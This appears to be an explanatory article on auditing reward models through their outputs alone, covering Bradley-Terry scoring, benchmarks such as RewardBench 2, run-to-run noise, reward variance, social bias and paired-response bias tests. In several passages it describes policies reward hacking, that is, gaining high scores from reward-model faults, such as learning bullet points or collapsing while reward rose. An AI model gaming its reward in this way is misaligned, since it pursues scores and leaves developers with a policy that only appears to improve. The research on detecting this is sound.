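# Testing reward models through their outputs, without access to their weights

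## What a reward model does and what can be seen from outside it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. In practice, it is almost always a modified language model. Some versions take two responses and return a choice between them. Developers use reward models in place of human judgment because training a chatbot takes far more graded answers than people could grade by hand. The policy is the language model that learns from the scores, or whose answers are selected by score.

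In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 for games and robotics. Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated reward models in 2018, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text summarisation in 2020.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training a reward model starts with a labeller, who reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. This gives a preference pair. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the labellers are usually crowdworkers interpreting a developer's guidelines, and that the labels often mix several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model combines these interpretations and aims into one number.

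Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the finished text into a single score. They tie the scores to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

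Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt. If they are 2.1 and 1.3, the difference is 0.8, and the model's probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

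The training labels constrain only the gap between two responses' scores, not the scores themselves. Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 7.1 and 6.3, but the gap is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the standard training objective.

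So if a reward model gives 2.1 to an answer about tax law and 0.4 to a poem, that does not mean the tax answer is better. A tester also can't compare raw scores from different reward models, since each model has its own arbitrary offset. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero on every prompt, but that is a convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, adds that the absolute score is not a probability that the answer is correct. The safe practice is to compare responses to the same prompt under the same reward model and average the differences. Score differences from different reward models are somewhat easier to compare than raw scores, because the formula turns each difference into a probability, but that helps only if both models' probabilities match how often people agree with them.

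### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats over many batches. A frozen copy of the starting policy serves as an anchor, and the policy pays a penalty for drifting away from it:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

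In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers fine-tune the policy on the selected responses. Lambert reports that successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Picking the best response within each prompt avoids the offset problem. Lambert's companion code also includes a variant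 that picks the top responses from all prompts pooled together, where the arbitrary offsets can determine which prompts end up in the training data.

All of these procedures search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy obtains high scores by means its developers did not want. Gehrmann describes the mechanism as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model. In an early case Gehrmann gives, researchers rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the generators produced disfluent text that scored well. Current reward models have subtler faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to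 hear), despite earlier work on all three.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model. It scores each response separately with a single number, and a tester obtains a preference by subtracting one response's score from another's.

A generative reward model writes out a judgment, from which the tester reads a score or a preference. Its instructions commonly ask for a short comparison of two responses, then a verdict in a fixed format. The verdict can depend on which response comes first, so *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for individual users' preferences, shuffles the order. The verdict can also change between runs because the model samples its words. Lambert mentions setting the sampling temperature to 0 to reduce this variance.

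The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above and solve it for the best policy:

π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) × π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained policy and the frozen reference give to the response, and Z(x) is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. Rearranging gives

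r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. If β = 0.1 and DPO raised the log-probability of response A by 12 and that of response B by 4, both relative to the reference, the implicit rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, and the preference for A is again 0.69.

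To compute this reward from outside, a tester needs log-probabilities from both the trained model and its reference, which a chat interface that returns only text doesn't provide. With them, a tester can run the same paired tests on all of these models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how preference training can amplify a policy's biases, reports one such test on 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a response with the keyword "AI" and a similar one without it, and the researchers compared the rewards. Their scalar reward model scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of pairs, and a DPO model's implicit reward did so in 74.4%. The scalar model's mean scores were 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without. Neither mean is meaningful alone, but the difference of 0.61 is, because both groups cover the same prompts and the offsets cancel.

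### What the interface returns decides which tests are possible

Writers on auditing usually classify access by how much of the system an auditor can reach. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for algorithm audits, defines black-box access as submitting inputs and reading outputs, and white-box access as access to everything, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation and internal evaluations. For reward models, black-box access needs to be divided further. In the table, an attribute is a describable feature of a response, such as bold text, and bias strength is the average change in score when a tester adds the attribute and keeps the rest of the response as constant as possible.

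| What the tester receives | What the tester can measure | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two responses | How often the version with an attribute wins; whether rewording or reordering flips the choice | The size of a preference in any single pair |
| A score for each response | Bias strength; weakening of a preference short of a flip; rankings of many responses | The grounds for the score |
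| A score with a written rationale | The same, and whether the stated reasons predict the scores | Proof that the rationale produced the score |
| Logged scores from a past training run | Which features went with high scores, and when | Responses that the policy never wrote |

A choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly the model prefers the winner. If a typo in the prompt shrinks the gap between their scores from 2.0 to 0.2, the choice stays the same while the model's confidence in it falls from 0.88 to 0.55, and only a tester who can see the scores will notice. Without scores, the win rate over many pairs gives a coarse measure of preference strength. A tester can also do best-of-N selection with choices alone by comparing the current winner with each new candidate, which takes seven comparisons for eight responses. The result is reliable only if the choices are consistent,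 with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Rationales are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. A typical judging prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) asks for a brief justification and then a score from 1 to 10. A justification that praises accuracy does not show that accuracy affected the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models, includes a prompt that can be used to test such a hypothesis. A separate evaluator receives one stated scoring mechanism as its only criterion and picks which of two responses should score higher. If the reward model's scores repeatedly disagree with those picks, the stated mechanism does not explain them well.

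Logged scores require no new queries, but they don't allow experiments. A tester may find that long responses scored well during training, but cannot lengthen one and score it again. Saved responses are more useful when someone can still run the scorer on them. *HERALD* (2026), which audited rewards for retrieving evidence rather than a preference model, reused 1,000 logged runs from each of four language models and rescored saved pools of eight candidate responses, without generating new ones. In the saved pools, 800 rows covered only 600 different questions, so the rows were not independent observations, a problem that other logs may share.

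A tester can work out which tests are possible before sending any queries by writing down what the interface accepts and returns. The toolbox in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) automates this step for robotics. Each reward model comes with a declaration of its supported queries and native outputs, and the toolbox runs only the tests that the declaration allows.

### Who tests from outside

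Outside auditors are the most obvious example of people who must test a reward model without access to its weights. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had yet openly released a reward model, and they studied ten open-source ones instead. Customers of a hosted scorer also see only what the paid interface returns. Many people inside laboratories have the same limitation. A team that trains a policy may call a scoring service that another team maintains and see only the scores.

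People who hold the weights run these tests too. During training, the policy receives only the reward model's scores, so training can exploit any fault that shows up in them, whatever its internal cause. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and that black-box tests do not depend on a system's inner workings and reflect how it would behave in practice. The same test can therefore compare reward models with quite different architectures. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained reward models of their own but still published code that searches for biases by scoring every possible one-token answer. Access to the weights does add something, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

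### Behavioural tests and the CheckList method

Behavioural or black-box testing, which comes from software engineering, checks a system against stated expectations without any knowledge of its internals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought it to language processing with a method called CheckList. They argued that a single accuracy figure gives little idea of where a model fails. CheckList users draw up a grid with capabilities, such as handling negation, as rows and three types of test as columns.

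A minimum-functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, modelled on programmers' unit tests. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional test changes it in a way that should push the output in a known direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on Google's commercial sentiment classifier through its paid interface, the classifier failed 76.4% of simple negation cases. Swapping place names changed its output in 20.8% of cases, and adding a plainly negative phrase made the predicted sentiment more positive in 34.6%. A team responsible for a different commercial classifier also used the method and found new bugs in its model, which had already been tested extensively.

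Invariance and directional tests require only an expectation about how two outputs relate, not labelled answers. They suit reward models because individual reward scores have no correct value.

The "Ties" subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark, is a usable example of a minimum functionality test. Each prompt in it has several correct answers. If the prompt asks for a prime number below ten, a reward model should score 2, 3, 5 and 7 all above 4 and 9. The benchmark also checks that the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training could push the policy more strongly towards one particular correct answer than towards correct answers in general.

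*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests invariance by making changes such as adding quotation marks for emphasis, then measuring whether the reward model's confidence in the better response drops. The test has to use the gap between the two responses' scores, because adding quotation marks changes the prompt, and both raw scores may then move by the same amount without any fault in the reward model.

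A directional test can start from a question that Christian and colleagues put to their ten models in both positive and negative wordings. The positive version asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. A tester would expect "love" to score above "murder" on the positive question and below it on the negative one. To pass, a model must reverse the order of the two words, so a lower raw score for "love" on the negative question would not be enough.

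## What held-out accuracy and public benchmarks establish

### The figures a training run already gives

A developer who trains a reward model gets the average loss and the pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs without extra work. Held-out pairs are labelled preference pairs that the developer keeps out of training, because a model can memorise the pairs it trained on. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, so guessing gives 50%. A model that has learned nothing gives each response an even chance of winning, so its loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69, and training should lower it.

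Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. Suppose two reward models each get 75 of 100 pairs right, but the two scores in every pair differ by 0.5 in the first model and by 4 in the second. The average loss is 0.60 for the first model and 1.02 for the second. The second model's loss is worse than guessing would give because it scores the wrong response 4 points higher in 25 of the pairs. Anyone who can see the scores can compute accuracy and loss on any set of labelled pairs.

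Held-out pairs usually come from the same labellers and the same kinds of prompt as the training pairs. If the labellers tended to choose longer answers, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will do well on the held-out pairs too. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the model has learned to predict its labellers' choices, but not whether those choices were good or how the model will score text unlike its training data.

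### How the public benchmarks set a harder test

Public benchmarks replace the developer's own pairs with shared ones. RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) has two responses per prompt, and the best models now score close to its ceiling. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2.

About 70% of the newer benchmark's prompts are unreleased questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its developers also checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. Reused prompts would make it hard to show that the benchmark predicts results on those tests, because the same material would appear in both. The developers began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking. The table shows the highest score among the top-ranked models in each of the six domains as of April 2026.

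| Domain | Prompts | How the developers established the right answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each response separately and had to agree | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote over responses, then a manual check of every item | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check of every item | 96.9 |
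| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Developers wrote and checked the items by hand | 90.6 |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing gives 25%. This test is stricter than judging pairs. A model that ranks 90% of the right-wrong pairs correctly could pass on as few as 70% of prompts, if no prompt has more than one error, or as many as 90%, if every failed prompt has all three pairs wrong.

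*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be broad, with about 3,200 prompts from real users sorted into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models of varying quality wrote the responses. GPT-4 then listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, and scored every response on a five-point scale. Responses with different scores became more than 18,000 preference pairs. To keep the pairs difficult, the team dropped those whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more. The benchmark also has a best-of-N set, in which the reward model must score one winning response above each of at least two losing ones.

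The labels in this benchmark come from GPT-4, which limits what a score can show. Zhou and colleagues asked human annotators to judge 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that scores much above those figures is reproducing GPT-4's judgments, including some that people would reject.

### What leading models score

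As of April 2026, the highest average on *RewardBench 2* was 84.1, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, scored 79.5, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Both date from 2025, so these results do not cover the newest models. The averages also hide large differences between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 on maths and Skywork scored 77.6, so a team that needs to score mathematical answers would rank Gemini above Skywork.

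*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on the same benchmark, with 93.4% for GPT-5-chat and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. They split each prompt's four responses into three separate pairs and left out the Ties domain, which makes the test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 90.1% in their format, more than ten points above its result in the original one.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score in the *RMB* paper, 0.738, among models from 2024. It got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the helpfulness best-of-N lists. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so part of GPT-4o's lead may come from agreement within one model family.

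RewardBench 2 and RMB sometimes disagree about which of two reward models is better. An early 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores higher than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart on RewardBench 2 (75.8 to 73.1) but lower on RMB (0.602 to 0.693). Gehrmann argues that such conflicts are to be expected because a reward model reflects the policies of the organisation and application it serves, which makes general-purpose rankings of doubtful use. Narrow tools can also compete with large models on the tasks they were built for. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on the hard translation items of a multilingual reward benchmark, and it beat GPT-4o on English to Chinese (86 to 80) but lost on Chinese to English (59 to 77).

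### How much a score moves between runs

A difference between two scores means little until a tester knows how much one model's score varies between runs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one reward model on the same test data three times, changing only the batch size (the number of texts processed together). Accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of one, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. On the test set's 985 prompts, the difference between the lowest and highest scores is about 50 verdicts.

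The investigation found several causes. Padding the shorter texts in a batch to a common length slightly changes the results of low-precision arithmetic. For some models, the software cut off the final token, where the model produces its score. In a model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, the batching itself was faulty. Five identical copies of one text in a single batch got scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The user had also run the original model with the wrong chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

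With the correct template and two changes to how text length was handled, the same model's accuracy stayed between 0.452 and 0.461. A stronger model ranged from 0.764 to 0.776 and an older one from 0.590 to 0.600. Interconnects expects an unavoidable error of 1 to 3% on most results. The corrected runs give little support to its suggestion that models with wider average score gaps between chosen and rejected responses should be less sensitive to this noise. The stronger model had an average gap of 2.64 and the older one 0.82, yet the accuracy of each varied by about one percentage point.

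A tester without access to the software can estimate this noise by sending the same prompt and response many times, in different batches where the interface allows it. The spread of the scores is the noise floor, and a single difference smaller than that is not evidence of a fault. The choice of prompts adds a separate error. With 160 prompts and an accuracy of 66%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Skywork's lead of 4.4 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on precise instruction following is about seven prompts.

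### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

Developers use benchmark accuracy as a substitute for training a policy and evaluating it, because it takes less compute to measure. The evidence that this works is strongest for best-of-N selection. *RewardBench 2* used one language model to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

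Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The same team used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, so a difference of almost 20 points on the benchmark had little effect on the policy.

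Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on a different kind of prompt. In these cases, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark did not improve the policy at all. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. An outside tester cannot tell from a reward model's scores which base model it was built from, and has to ask the supplier.

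By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures of reward model quality and found that accuracy best predicted human ratings of policies trained with DPO. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models against each other had almost no correlation with those ratings. Lai and colleagues point out that this study covers only training on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new responses and can move towards ones that the reward model overrates.

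*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the accuracy of reward models of graded quality with the regret of the resulting policies, which is the true quality lost by optimising an imperfect reward model. How well accuracy predicted regret depended on the test set. For the same total number of responses, accuracy predicted regret better with several responses per prompt than with two, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. This supports the move away from single pairs. As more of the test prompts were reworded, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of regret for PPO.

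The clearest case of accuracy failing to predict the outcome comes from Lai and colleagues, who compared two generative reward models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B unsound reasons | RRM-32B unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
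| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each model, using the same settings. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

The researchers' explanation is in the last two columns of the table, which show how often a reward model picked the right response but gave a reason that did not match a reference explanation. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic response, but does so because that response has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to write bullet points.

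Lai and colleagues combine the two measures into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both the right choice and a sound reason. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B makes the right choice on 74.7% of pairs, but 59% of those choices lack a sound reason, so its fidelity score is 30.6%. Across their reward models, the fidelity score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

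These correlations rest on a few reward models, and one collapsed policy can dominate such a small sample. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied only between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show much correlation. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, though the researchers checked its judgments against human annotators. The comparison still needs only the reward model's written output, so an outside tester can repeat it on any generative reward model.

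### Why the spread of scores matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no signal, even when the order of the scores is perfect. The researchers measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt:

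reward variance = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. Reward variance can differ even when accuracy is the same. For example, suppose the policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each about 25% of the time, and almost never writes an expert answer or gibberish.

| Response | How often the policy writes it | Score from model A | Score from model B |
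|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answer | Almost never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Usual answer, best | 25% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Usual answer, second | 25% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Usual answer, third | 25% | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Usual answer, worst | 25% | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both models rank the six responses in the same order, so their accuracy is identical on all 15 possible pairs. Their overall ranges are also the same, but the reward variance is 0.20 for model A and 0.0005 for model B.

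In a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each response, and ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, a training step raises that number in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For the best usual answer, this product is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 under model A and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under model B, so the increase is 20 times smaller with model B. In best-of-N selection, the two models would always pick the same response, because only the order of the scores matters.

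For ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward. The limit is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so lower variance means a higher limit. In the example, model A's variance is 400 times model B's, so the limit for model B is about 7.4 times as long, other things equal. They also show that low variance makes the gradient of the training objective small and keeps it from growing quickly.

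One experiment used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgment. One of the reward models tested ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together, so it had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of only 59 to 66% on the policy's own responses, with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The policy trained with the perfectly accurate model improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate ones.

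After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the inclusion of a reward model built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

High variance alone does not make a reward model good, since random scores would also have high variance. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the policies' true quality did not rise to match. Even with better reward models, long training can lower true quality through reward hacking. A reward model's variance also differs from one policy to another, so a benchmark with fixed responses cannot measure it.

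A tester can measure reward variance from outputs alone, as long as they include scores. The tester samples perhaps ten responses per prompt from the policy, scores them, computes the variance within each prompt and averages over prompts. An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the result. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so before comparing reward models, the tester has to put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on a shared set of responses.

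Scale affects training too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty β by that constant. A larger constant leaves the rankings unchanged but moves the policy further from its starting point. Developers often correct a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for length, and check the result on a fixed set of responses. The paper also proves that no score on such a set, including accuracy, can establish whether the correction worked or merely pushed the policy towards a different fault, because that depends on what the newly trained policy writes.

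### Social bias in highly ranked reward models

Benchmarks can also miss a fault because few of their items would reveal it. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) looked at social bias, which the standard benchmarks barely cover. They converted existing datasets into pairs and tested 27 models on them, including some DPO-trained policies scored through their implicit rewards.

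The conversion depends on whether a dataset has right answers. Each item in Moral Stories describes a situation, an intention and two courses of action, one that respects a social norm and one that breaks it. The situation and intention become the prompt, and the two courses of action become the responses. The prompt leaves out the norm, so the reward model has to score the responses without it. The result is an ordinary accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the norm-respecting action higher.

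Other datasets pair two variants of a text, neither of which is the right answer. Paired WinoGender sentences differ in a pronoun. In one example, a technician tells a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. StereoSet pairs a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. For these datasets, the researchers report log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores a given variant higher. Zero means no preference. Log-odds depend only on which variant scores higher, so they are comparable across reward models with different scales.

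On StereoSet, where positive log-odds favour the anti-stereotype, four of the five models the study examined most closely had overall log-odds between −0.04 and −0.21, which looks close to neutral. The breakdown for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 shows how such a figure can arise.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Share won by the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
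| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model prefers gender and occupational stereotypes but avoids racial ones, and these opposite preferences nearly cancel out. The religion result is less certain because it comes from only 78 pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational ones. None had a significant preference against either type.

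Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared these results with the original RewardBench scores, which were available for 24 of the models. Higher benchmark scores correlated with higher accuracy on the safety, moral and ethical datasets (rank correlation 0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). They did not predict avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37, not statistically significant) or the size of gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09). Dedicated reward models near the top of the ranking preferred gender and occupational stereotypes much as those near the bottom did.

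Even the positive correlations may have little to do with the benchmark. Those for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same base-model family, so a model's family seems to predict its avoidance of these stereotypes better than its rank does. The study did not train any policies, so it remains unclear how far these preferences would carry over into a chatbot's behaviour.

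Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM showed almost no gender preference on WinoGender, with log-odds of 0.033, but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models on StereoSet, at −0.687. Avoiding stereotypes can also come with a preference for irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text strongly reversed that preference and turned the model's overall avoidance of stereotypes into a mild preference for them.

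Prompt format also mattered on one set of everyday moral judgments. A 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt asked for a morally acceptable action instead of posing a fixed question. Anyone who converts a dataset into pairs should therefore try at least two prompt formats before attributing a bias to the reward model.

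## Testing for a suspected bias with paired responses

Ghazaryan and Dönmez took their pairs from existing datasets, but most suspected faults have no ready-made dataset. A tester who thinks a reward model overrates flattery, for example, has to make the pairs. Each should be a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. If the version with the attribute keeps scoring higher, the attribute is the likely cause.

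### The procedure

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, describe a version of the test that uses only inputs and outputs. The steps are:

1. Name the attribute in words that let a reader, or a language model, tell whether a response has it. "Opens by praising the user's question" works better than "flattering". The idea can come from a hunch, a complaint or an automated search, which a later section covers.
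2. Choose prompts like those on which developers will use the reward model, and collect ordinary responses to them.
3. Make the pairs. A separate language model, the rewriter, edits each response so that it has or lacks the attribute. Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter to make minimal edits, keep the length and tone, and leave existing mistakes alone.
4. Score both versions with the reward model.
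5. Subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, and average over all pairs.
6. Show the same pairs to a reference judge, either people or a separate language model, and record which version the judge prefers.

The average from step 5 is the bias strength:

bias strength of A = mean of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

Each pair counts as 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average is the judge's win rate. Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias when its bias strength is above zero and the judge's win rate is below 0.5. It is also a fault if the reward model penalises an attribute that the judge prefers.

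The table shows eight invented pairs for the attribute "opens by praising the question".

| Pair | Score with praise | Score without | Difference | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | +1.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | 0 |

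The eight differences add up to 4.0, so their mean, the bias strength, is 0.50. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 1.32. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.43, and dividing that by √8 gives a standard error of 0.15. With eight pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors either way, from 0.14 to 0.86. This range excludes zero, so the invented reward model favours praise on prompts like these. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means the higher-scoring response has a 62% chance of being preferred. The interval assumes that the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The permutation tests in the next section don't need that assumption.

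If a tester ignored the pairing and treated the two columns of scores as separate groups, the mean difference would be the same but the standard error would be 0.85, because scores vary much more between prompts than between versions. The interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.3, which includes zero, so the tester could not tell whether there was a bias.

The judge's win rate is 0.25, but the upper end of its interval, calculated the same way, is 0.57. Eight pairs are therefore enough to show that the reward model favors praise, but not that the judge disfavors it.

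### Why scores of ordinary responses mislead

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why we can't test for a bias just by scoring a large set of existing responses and checking whether those with the attribute score higher, although this would be easier. If the negative responses in a sample also have more typos, a reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will appear to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, since the typos and the sentiment still occur together.

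Real attributes overlap in the same way. Longer answers often contain more information, so Lamparth and colleagues regard part of the correlation between length and reward as legitimate. They also cite work in which training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic and shortened its responses from 877 to 734 characters. A reward model that gives higher scores to flattery could appear to penalize length when tested on such responses.

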